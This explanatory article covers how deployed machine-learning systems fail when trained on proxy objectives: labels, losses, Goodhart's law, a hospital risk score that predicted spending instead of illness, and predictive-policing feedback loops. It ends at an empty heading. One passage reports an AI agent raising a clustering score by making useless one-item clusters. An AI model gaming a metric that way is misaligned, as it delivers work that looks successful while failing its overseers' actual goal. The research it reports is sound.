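# When deployed learning systems are trained on the wrong objective, and whether feedback can correct them

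## How a learning system gets its objective, and how the objective can be wrong

Machine learning builds software from examples. A programmer chooses the examples and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until it scores well on that measure. Hospitals use such systems to pick patients for extra care, police forces to match faces in photographs, city governments to look for welfare fraud, and social media companies to decide which posts come first. Companies train chat models like ChatGPT partly in the same way. The people who pay for these systems and the people affected by them mostly want things that no database contains, such as better health or an honest answer. So developers train on something they can count and hope it is a good enough substitute. Sometimes it isn't, and then a system can do exactly what its developers trained it to do and still cause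 harm.

### From a goal to an action

Several choices lie between what somebody wants and what a system does. Courts in the United States, for instance, use risk scores to help decide whether to release an arrested person before trial.

The intended goal is what the people who commission a system, or who live with its effects, want it to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. One possible goal for pretrial release, given in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018), is to detain fewer people while keeping the public safe. A judge may also consider the defendant's well-being, or who depends on the defendant for care. A scoring system typically predicts only new arrests and missed court dates. These are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of the intended goal, and people choose them before training begins.

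Next the developer needs a label, the recorded value that a model learns to predict for each example. Records show whether a released defendant was arrested, not whether they committed a crime. The makers of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, define reoffending as a new misdemeanour or felony arrest within two years. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, object that this definition does not account for false arrests or for crimes that never led to an arrest.

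Training then needs one number to push down. This is the loss, which measures how far the predictions lie from the labels. A common version is the average squared error:

L = (1/n) · Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of people, xᵢ is the information on file about person i, f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction and yᵢ is the label. Training changes f step by step to reduce L. The court actually cares about whether the person goes on to commit a crime, which we can call yᵢ*. The formula doesn't include yᵢ*, so training brings the model closer to it only to the extent that yᵢ matches it. The loss is also a proxy for the harm that errors cause. Squaring penalizes guesses that are too high and too low equally, though a needless month in jail is not the same harm as a violent crime. For systems that choose actions, such as a program that plays a game, developers usually use a reward, a number that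 training increases, and the same problem arises.

Once a system is in use, people often judge whether it works by counting how many of its predictions match the label it was trained on. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) warn in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* that this hides serious harm, because the test contains the same mistake as the training. Counting errors also treats them as interchangeable. Mitchell and colleagues compare a person who cannot get a loan for education with a person who cannot get one for a holiday home. A tally of wrong refusals gives both the same weight.

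The last step is setting the threshold, the score above which a system's output is reported or acted on. A lower threshold catches more true cases but produces more false positives, cases that the system flags or matches wrongly. Programmes often set the threshold according to how many places they have, rather than how many people need one. Using a single threshold for everyone can also be unfair. If the label understates need in one group, people in that group have to be worse off than others to reach the threshold.

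### What counts as a specification failure

A specification failure is harm that arises because a system's objective, data or success measure doesn't match the intended goal, even though the system performs well by that measure. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue that bias from mismeasured labels is harder to detect than other kinds.

A wrong objective is different from poor prediction and from misuse. If a lender's model predicts repayment poorly, the label may still be good, and better data may fix the problem. If a college builds a sound model to find students who would fail without tutoring, then uses the list to refuse them a place next year, it has misused a model whose objective had nothing wrong with it.

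*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recommends a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which it credits to Chouldechova and colleagues, to help tell these apart. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and consider which worries would remain. Any that would disappear were about prediction, while those that remain are usually about the label or what people do with the score.

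Real cases tend to mix all three faults. Many American school districts rate teachers with "value-added" models, which use changes in pupils' test scores to measure good teaching, though tests capture only part of what a teacher does. The ratings can also be very unstable. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, a bigger change than any teacher's work could explain. Ratings this unstable cannot justify firing teachers, yet Guerdan and colleagues list teacher scoring among the systems that have contributed to unwarranted firings.

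Specification failures have at least five causes:

1. The label measures something else. A clinic wants to predict who will choose to skip an appointment, but its records also count people who had no way of getting there.
2. The label is recorded only where someone looked. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan.
3. The test data leave out some of the people affected. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light absorbed by the skin, performed poorly in Black patients, probably because the training data came mostly from White patients.
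4. The success measure counts one kind of error and ignores another. An emergency department that counts only needless urgent examinations will overlook the critically ill patient still in the waiting room.
5. The system changes the data it learns from. When an investigation by a child-welfare agency helps a family, the file shows a good outcome, and a model trained on the file may rate similar families as safe to leave alone.

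The child-welfare problem comes from *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022). The clinic and the oximeter come from Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide that grew out of work with dozens of health organisations. In their experience, training a model on the wrong label is far more common than training it on the right label and getting poor predictions. This is an impression from practice, not a survey result, but it covers many deployed systems, including a hospital risk score that predicted spending when its users wanted to predict illness. They class the oximeter as having the right target but measuring it inaccurately. It is also a specification failure if the maker tests the device on the same kind of patients, because the device then passes despite its errors.

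Gaps in the labels and systems that alter their own data are problems only when a decision affects the outcome. A model that estimates the nutrients in a meal has neither problem, because its predictions don't change the meal. Guerdan and colleagues point out that laboratory studies of people working with AI often use tasks like this, while in real deployments decisions often do affect the outcome.

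When a model is trained on the wrong label, giving it more information about each person can make it worse at predicting the outcome we care about. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show this in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but one lives where police patrol heavily, and neighbourhood has little effect on whether anyone offends. Heavy patrols lead to more arrests per offence, so the person living there has probably offended less. Police are still more likely to arrest that person again. Adding neighbourhood to a model trained on arrests therefore improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

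Their rule is to drop a piece of information if, with the model's other inputs held fixed, it correlates with the label and the true outcome in opposite directions. Developers seldom have data on the true outcome, so they have to assume the sign of its correlation with the information. If the label differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, more information generally helps, in line with the usual advice.

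### Goodhart's law

A proxy that starts out good can also fail under pressure. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in an article on monetary policy that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Keith Hoskin reworked the remark in the 1990s, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law the wording that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

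Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that the slogan covers. They write G for the goal and M for the proxy, and imagine someone who accepts every option for which M is at least a threshold c.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest kind, and it affects every inexact measure. Let the measure M equal the goal G plus random noise. An option with a very high M probably has a high G, but its noise is probably high too, so G tends to fall short of M. If G and the noise are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, the expected G is half of M. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. A statistician who knows how noisy the measure is can correct the estimates, but halving every score doesn't change the ranking.

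In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches extreme cases where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its designers allowed for, which is when the damage is worst. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a software example in which an AI agent ran its own experiments to improve a score for the coherence of a hierarchy of clusters. The agent found that more and finer clusters raised the score, and the deep levels ended up with one item per cluster, which was useless. The developers added a limit and another measure, but in 15 runs with more than 150 iterations, the agent never met all three usability criteria at once.

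Causal Goodhart happens when someone intervenes and breaks the link between proxy and goal. A teacher who alters the marks raises M without improving learning. Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with their own aims. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed" history, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it leaves the goal less well met. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, which is roughly how often very large gaps occur. If such gaps are rare but possible, a hard enough search can find them. The score then keeps rising while the intended goal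 is met less and less well, which is called over-optimisation. Developers rarely know the shape of the tail beforehand.

### Ten people and three places

A good correlation can guarantee little, as an invented example shows. A town has three places on a home-help scheme and ten older residents who might want one. The council has no record of need, so it ranks the residents by how often they rang its helpline last year.

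| Resident | Help needed (hours a week) | Helpline calls |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 |
| B | 11 | 7 |
| C | 10 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 10 |
| E | 8 | 9 |
| F | 7 | 9 |
| G | 3 | 3 |
| H | 2 | 2 |
| I | 1 | 2 |
| J | 1 | 1 |

Calls and need are strongly correlated, at about 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match. But a threshold of nine calls wrongly selects D, E and F, who need 23 hours of help in total, and passes over A, B and C, who need 33.

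The correlation is high mainly because G, H, I and J need little and call little. But among the six residents with a serious claim to a place, the correlation is about −0.73. A, B and C may call rarely because they are hard of hearing and hate the telephone, and even a perfect forecast of next year's calls would not help them.

### Where a correction can come from

Corrective feedback is information that people use to change a system's objective or behaviour. It can come from recorded outcomes, audits, or the preferences and complaints of users and affected people.

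Recorded outcomes are easy to collect, but they can mislead. If the town waits for next year's call log, and the scheme's staff meanwhile tell clients to ring whenever they have a question, D, E and F will ring more than ever and the log will seem to confirm the ranking. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs change the data on which people later train or judge it. The council would learn more from falls and hospital admissions. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this sort of check, in which developers train on one proxy and test against several others. The others have to differ in kind from the first. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS would probably agree with other scores built on arrests, and that the agreement would be falsely reassuring.

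People can also say what they want, through ratings, surveys or choices between two options. If someone visits A and asks, A can explain things that a call log doesn't record. But a record of preferences is still a proxy for what people want, and so is a preference model, which developers train to predict which answer a person would choose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical model that rewards long answers because informative answers tend to be long.

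An audit is a test of a system's behaviour by someone outside the team that built it. Auditors can judge the system against its intended goal instead of the label it was trained on. Obermeyer and colleagues say that no basic automated check will reveal a wrong label, so a person has to state what the system ought to predict and then measure it. They sort people into bands by score and compare groups within each band on several measures of the real need. A complaint covers far fewer cases, but it may reveal a fact that is not in any dataset.

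Neither one changes anything by itself. The council could commission home visits, learn that it had chosen the wrong three residents, and still keep its list. Someone must have the authority to retrain a model on a better label or switch it off, and a reason to do so that they cannot ignore. So in each case we need to ask whether the feedback contains information that the proxy lacked, and whether anyone has to act on it.

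## A hospital risk score that predicted spending instead of illness

Many American hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment, so that a condition like diabetes is less likely to lead to an emergency. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to decide who should get a place. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. One of the most widely used scores predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. They did not name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth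 algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's Optum division.

At the hospital in the study, the software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs, to estimate the patient's total medical spending for the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward for the programme anyone who scored above the 97th percentile (the top 3%). For each patient above the 55th percentile, it sent the primary care doctor background information and asked whether the patient would benefit from the programme.

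### Why spending looked like a good label

Sicker people receive more care on average, so spending and illness are strongly correlated. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that spending data is available in many datasets and needs no cleaning. Health has no single agreed measure, and the programmes were partly meant to save money.

The industry also judged these products by how well they predicted cost, as the Society of Actuaries did when it compared ten of the most widely used scores. A company that switched to predicting illness would probably have done worse in that comparison.

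Total spending is an odd target even for a hospital that only wants to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes don't reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent sudden crises, which might avoid the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, but they increase spending on things like primary care and help at home.

Illness is also a proxy. A hospital ideally wants to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme, but benefit is much harder to predict than illness, so the hospital assumes that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most.

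### Equal scores, unequal illness

Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial algorithm in this much detail. The team had the scores, the inputs, the label and the patients' medical records, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. They compared how ill Black and White patients with the same score were during the year the score was meant to forecast.

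At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia than White patients with the same score. Their diabetes was worse too, by an amount the team associates with a 30% difference in mortality.

The researchers then simulated a list without this gap. They replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase is a good measure of how far the ranking was from treating equally ill patients equally, but a real score would probably raise the share by less. The simulation used each patient's actual number of conditions, which a hospital doesn't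 yet know when it has to choose patients.

Doctors had the final say over who joined, but they corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from among those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, while picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have made it 26.9%.

### Accurate on cost and biased on health

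Checking the score against its label, cost, would have revealed almost no problem, because Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs the following year. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Some simplified numbers show how this leads to bias:

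1. Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to a White patient's costs, and a Black patient with the same conditions costs $1,800 less.
2. A perfect model gives a score of $8,000 to everyone who will cost $8,000.
3. White patients with that score have 8,000 / 2,000 = 4 conditions.
4. Black patients with that score have (8,000 + 1,800) / 2,000 = 4.9 conditions.

Even if a model predicted everyone's costs exactly, Black patients would have almost one more condition than other patients with the same score. Training a real model on more spending records would only bring it closer to predicting costs exactly.

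All the patients in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes. Poorer patients may struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work, some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat them differently. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. The type of spending in the Obermeyer study also differed, with Black patients having fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis.

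Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't help when the bias is in the label, and adding it to improve the cost forecast could make the bias worse. In the example above, a model with race as an input would learn to subtract $1,800 from every Black patient's score. Mhasawade and colleagues argue more generally that fitting a separate model for each group to be fairer on a biased label can directly cause unfairness on the true outcome.

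### When extra information makes the score worse

Other kinds of extra information can also do harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, who showed this for arrest records in their "kitchen sink" paper, also tested it on the hospital case. They trained two models to predict future cost, using the artificial dataset that Obermeyer's team released, which imitates the statistics of the real records. The larger model used 150 pieces of information, including past spending, age, sex and race. The smaller one used only the 128 that described current health.

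They then counted how many of each model's selected patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more of these high-need patients at every programme size they tried. It also selected more Black patients.

Their theorem explains how this can happen. Let X be the information in the smaller model and Z the extra information. Y is the true outcome and Y′ is the label. If each model makes the best possible prediction of Y′ from its inputs, then

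(larger model's error on Y) − (smaller model's error on Y) = V − 2C

The errors are average squared errors. V is the amount by which Z improves the prediction of the label, and it is never negative. C is the average covariance between the larger model's prediction and the true outcome among people with the same X. It measures whether, among these people, adding Z tends to raise predictions more for those with higher true outcomes.

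If the label is the true outcome, C equals V and the difference is −V, so extra information can only help. If C is zero or negative, any extra information that changes the predictions makes them worse. The paper's rule for dropping inputs is based on this case. An input can do harm even if it correlates with the label and the true outcome in the same direction, because predictions get worse whenever C is less than half of V.

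Past spending is probably a good example. If two patients are equally ill today, the one who spent much more last year will probably spend more next year too, perhaps because they find it easier to see a doctor, but they won't necessarily be sicker. Dropping past spending is still a second-best solution, for developers who have only the wrong label. If developers can measure the true outcome for even a small group of patients, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend using that group to test which inputs help.

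### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues also tried replacing the label. They trained three models on the hospital's records, again without race, and tested them on patients they had left out of the training data. The models differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

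| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the score to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The new group accounted for less of the total spending than the old one, but almost as much of the avoidable spending. So even a hospital that cared only about preventing expensive emergencies would have lost very little by predicting illness.

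The team then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data and also found the bias. The data covered 3,695,943 patients, about 75 times as many as the hospital study. By the manufacturer's measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

Together they tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new label was partly about health and the test counted chronic conditions. Blood tests would have been a more independent check. The 84% reduction also comes from an experiment, not from a corrected product in use, though the paper describes plans to include the improvements in a later version.

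### Illness that nobody has recorded

A count of chronic conditions also has a weakness, because a condition is recorded only if the patient sees a doctor who notices it and writes it down. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the records miss. It used data from UK Biobank, a research project that tested the blood of all its volunteers, whether or not a doctor had ordered a test.

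Some of the 186,449 participants had results in the range for a disease but no diagnosis or treatment on file. This was true of 19% of those with results in the range for diabetes, 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia. Within five years, doctors had recorded 81% of the missed diabetes cases but only 31% of the missed anaemia cases. A single abnormal result is not a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably decide that a borderline one doesn't matter. But even in the group with the most severe anaemia, only 54% had a record after five years.

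Jeong and colleagues then trained models to choose which undiagnosed people to test. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with disease-range results than models trained on the blood tests. For diabetes, the whole difference came from non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of the undiagnosed non-white people with diabetes-range results, compared with 89% for the model trained on blood tests. But the blood-test model selected 74% of all undiagnosed non-white participants for testing, and only about 3% of those it selected had a diabetes-range result.

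Later diagnoses aren't a reliable way to judge such models either. Among the anaemia models compared, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at finding people whose blood tests already showed anaemia.

In these data, doctors recorded anaemia more often in non-white people and in people from the most deprived areas, and severity did not explain the difference. A correction therefore cannot assume that records always miss more illness in disadvantaged groups, and the American gap of 4.8 conditions to 3.8 could be too small or too large. To find out, someone would have to test a sample of patients regardless of whether they had seen a doctor. Test results can also improve the label. When Jeong and colleagues added the blood results to the recorded diagnoses, they recovered part of what the models had lost.

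### What changed after 2019

New York's health commissioner and its financial services regulator wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, the date of the journal issue that carried the study. They told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate, or to stop using it. According to the Star Tribune, UnitedHealth replied that its cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but the problem was that the model had been designed to predict cost instead of illness. The company added that the product used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in care, which doctors could then address.

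In 2020 Congress asked for a federal review of algorithms based on race and ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, but this score used neither. A broader rule in the Federal Register (2024) included a section on discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". Hospitals and others covered by the rule had to make reasonable efforts to identify such tools by May 2025. By then the health department had removed several online compliance guides and was reorganizing, which left its enforcement plans unclear, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*. A court later struck down parts of the rule, but the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) describes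 those parts as being about gender identity.

The rule puts the duty on organisations that mostly buy their software from someone else. It also excludes billing and administrative tools, as Crowell & Moring explain in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, so the same cost forecast might be covered in one use and exempt in another.

A separate federal rule required developers of certified health software to supply "model cards" for predictive tools. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists what these include, such as the intended use, known risks and training data. ONC, the federal office for health technology, proposed dropping this requirement in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Its summary of the *HTI-5 Final Rule* describes a general reduction in requirements but doesn't mention model cards. Disclosure might not have been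 enough in this case, because the industry openly used cost as its label and the harm came to light only when researchers compared the scores with medical records.

That comparison no longer needs a large study. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method for choosing the least biased of several available labels, and demonstrates it on 1,024 patients from the dataset that Obermeyer's team released. But the comparison still requires the patients' race, which many insurers don't have. Race or ethnicity was missing for 47.6% of the 350,463 patients in *Improving Models to Predict Care Utilization Using Machine Learning* (2026), a study of insurance data from Johns Hopkins.

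The same study shows that cost is still used as a label. It tests the Johns Hopkins ACG System, a widely used commercial product whose models predict expected costs, hospitalisation and readmission. The researchers tried to identify the 5% of patients with the highest costs, and described high cost and hospitalisation as general indicators of clinical risk. Their best machine-learning method ranked a high-cost patient above a patient outside that group 89.1% of the time, compared with 88.6% for ordinary logistic regression. Better methods of this kind make the spending forecast more accurate but do not change the label.

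Spending also determines payments in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public insurance programme that mainly serves older Americans. The government pays each plan a fixed amount per member, using a formula that predicts spending from age, diagnoses and similar facts. Spending is closer to the intended goal here, since the plans have to pay for members' care, but the formula is based on past spending, which was too low wherever people struggled to get care. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*, tested a correction on data from 4.3 million people. One version of their spending target estimated what patients from minority groups would have cost if they had used care as White patients did. This added $300 to $518 per person to the payments for these groups. The original formula explained 12.7% of the variation in actual spending,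 and the corrected one explained 12.6% or 12.7%, depending on the method. However, the extra money would go to the insurers, and Reitsma and colleagues warn that further rules would be needed to ensure it improved patients' care.

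## Why predictive policing can keep sending officers to the same places

The hospital score had the wrong label, but insurers recorded every patient's spending whether or not the score selected that patient. Police records are less complete, partly because officers find some crimes only when they are patrolling nearby. Software that directs patrols therefore affects which crimes enter its own training data. If it sends officers to one neighbourhood more than others, they will probably find more crime there, and the next forecast may send them back. Researchers have studied this feedback loop mostly with mathematical models and simulations. The loop's strength depends heavily on how much of a department's data comes from patrols rather than from the public.

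### Forecasting crime like earthquakes

Place-based predictive policing forecasts where crime will happen so that a department can send patrols there first. It grew out of hot-spot policing, in which analysts map recent crimes and send officers to the densest areas. In the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), Andrew Ferguson, who has written a book on big-data policing, dates the idea of predicting hot spots by algorithm to around 2009. Much of the research is about the software of PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, because the company published its method in academic journals.

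PredPol divides a city into a grid of small cells and uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. Its method comes from models of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Burglars may similarly return to a street they know, and a gang shooting may lead to retaliation. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give this formula for the predicted crime rate in cell r at time t:

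λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μ_r, is the cell's background rate. The sum covers every earlier incident in the cell, and tᵢ is the time of incident i. θ is the average number of further crimes that an incident sets off, and ω is the rate at which the effect fades. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary today initially adds 0.02 crimes a day to the cell's forecast, and this addition halves about every seven days. Each day the department sends officers to the cells with the highest forecasts.

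The incidents in this formula are entries in a police database. Ensign and colleagues call incidents "reported" if they come from residents and "discovered" if officers observe them on patrol. Many crimes are neither reported nor discovered. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites American survey figures suggesting that 63% of robberies are reported to the police but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults.

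The formula treats reported and discovered incidents alike and has no term for unrecorded crimes. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) describes a test in which the aftershock method predicted better than fixed hot spots alone or recent crimes alone. But the test compared the forecasts with police records, so it couldn't show where the records were wrong.

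### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tried PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because people report their drug use in a national health survey, which gives an estimate that doesn't depend on the police. They built a simulated population that matched the city's demographics and used the survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

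Estimated drug use varied little across Oakland, but neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011, and it mostly flagged places that were already over-represented in the police records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate, although estimated drug use was roughly the same in all these groups.

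This first simulation had no feedback loop, because recorded crime stayed the same wherever the algorithm sent patrols. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20% more crime in each cell the algorithm targeted, and added the extra incidents to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted that more and more of the city's crime would occur in the cells it was already targeting.

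PredPol replied that it did not predict drug crime. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company explained that officers might enforce drug laws selectively. PredPol thereby conceded that drug records are a poor proxy for drug crime, but its explanation doesn't show whether burglary records are much better. Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the argument applies to any crime records that cover some places better than others.

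Critics also pointed out that people don't always use drugs at home, where the study placed them. Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at parties and clubs. A home address is still a poor guide to the remaining third or so of incidents, which include street dealing. The second simulation doesn't have this weakness, because if patrols add incidents to the records, the forecasts will drift towards the targeted cells wherever people take drugs.

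### Two areas and one officer

Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with a much simpler model. A precinct has one officer and two areas, A and B. Its records are like an urn holding a red ball for each past incident in A and a black ball for each in B. Every morning someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area of that colour, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The goal is for each area's share of patrols to equal its share of crime.

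Suppose first that the officer is equally likely to find a crime in either area, so that each should get half the patrols. A's share instead settles at a random value. If the urn starts with a red balls and b black ones, the probability density of ending at a share x is proportional to

x^(a−1) · (1 − x)^(b−1)

If the model starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so a few chance discoveries in the first weeks can permanently set the pattern. If it starts with many balls, the share hardly changes. The two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. If their true crime rates were equal, the first would keep getting about 62% of the patrols and producing about 62% of the discovered crime, which would seem to confirm the original records.

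Now suppose the chance of finding a crime is 10% in A and 11% in B. B should get about 52% of the patrols, but in the long run it gets all of them. A visit to B adds slightly more balls on average than a visit to A, which makes the next visit to B more likely. This continues even after B's share of patrols passes 52%.

Reaching that long-run result can take a very long time, though. Ignoring chance, A's count grows in proportion to B's count raised to the power 10/11, so A's share of patrols falls slowly. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, A still has about 40% of the patrols after 14,000 more incidents, and one officer would need over 350 years to discover that many. The shift is faster when the gap in crime rates is wider, incidents are more frequent or the memory is shorter. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents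 a day, and gave every old record a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn converged on sending every patrol to the busier area, which should have had 56.7% of them.

### Adding reports from residents

Residents call the police whether or not an officer is nearby, and their reports weaken the loop. Let discovered and reported incidents have weights w_d and w_r, which add up to 1, and assume for now that both kinds occur at the true crime rate. Area A's long-run share of patrols is then

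x = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ )

Here λ is A's share of reported crime, which in this case is the share of patrols it ought to get. The other quantity, κ, compares the reports with the loop:

κ = w_r(r_A + r_B) / (w_d(d_B − d_A))

The r's are the two areas' rates of reported incidents and the d's are their rates of discovered incidents. Take a crime rate of 0.1 in A and 0.2 in B, with equal weights:

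1. λ = 0.1 / 0.3 = 1/3, so A should get 33.3% of the patrols.
2. κ = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.1) = 3.
3. x = 2 − √(4 − 1) = 0.268, so A actually gets 26.8%.

A no longer loses all its patrols, because its residents keep calling on days when the officer is in B. But B still gets more patrols than its rate warrants, because the officer spends more days there and records the incidents discovered on each visit. The error is smaller when the rates are closer together. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, A would get 46.4% of the patrols instead of 47.6%.

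Giving discovered incidents less weight also helps. If they had a tenth of the total weight in the worked example, A would get 32.5%, which is close to its fair share. A weight this low may be more realistic for crimes like burglary. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police on the scene make about 6%. The loop is likely to be much stronger for drug possession, which rarely has a victim who calls the police.

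### Discarding some of what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction for discovered incidents. After an officer finds a crime, the department draws a second ball from the urn and records the incident only if that ball is the other area's colour. If 90% of patrols go to A, the department discards 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B.

For example, suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10% and the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B. The officer finds about 90 crimes in A, of which the department keeps 9, and about 10 in B, of which it also keeps 9. The filtered records correctly show equal rates. The filter works for any crime rates. If p_A and p_B are the chances of a patrol in each area, and λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates, then the chance of adding an incident on a given day is p_A · λ_A · p_B for A and p_B · λ_B · p_A for B. The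 factor p_A · p_B cancels, so the ratio of the two chances is λ_A to λ_B.

The example throws away 82 of 100 incidents. A department could instead keep every incident and weight it in inverse proportion to the chance of a patrol in its area, as statisticians do in surveys that sample some groups more than others. Residents' reports don't need filtering, but reports from the area without a patrol have to count at full weight to make up for the discovered incidents that area lacks that day.

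The correction changes only the data that go into the software, so a department could use it without access to PredPol's code. In simulations of a year of policing in Oakland, PredPol's forecasts fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the right shares. With the correction, they still fluctuated, but around the right shares.

To use this weighting, a department would have to record which incidents its officers discovered and how likely a patrol was in each place. It would also have to send officers everywhere at least occasionally, because no weighting can make up for an area with no patrols.

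The hardest assumption to meet is that officers discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much occurs. If officers in A stop and search twice as many people as officers in B, the filter leaves that difference in the data. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the filter might not work without this assumption. It can undo the effect of uneven patrols, but it doesn't add information about crimes that neither officers nor residents recorded.

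### Retraining until nothing changes

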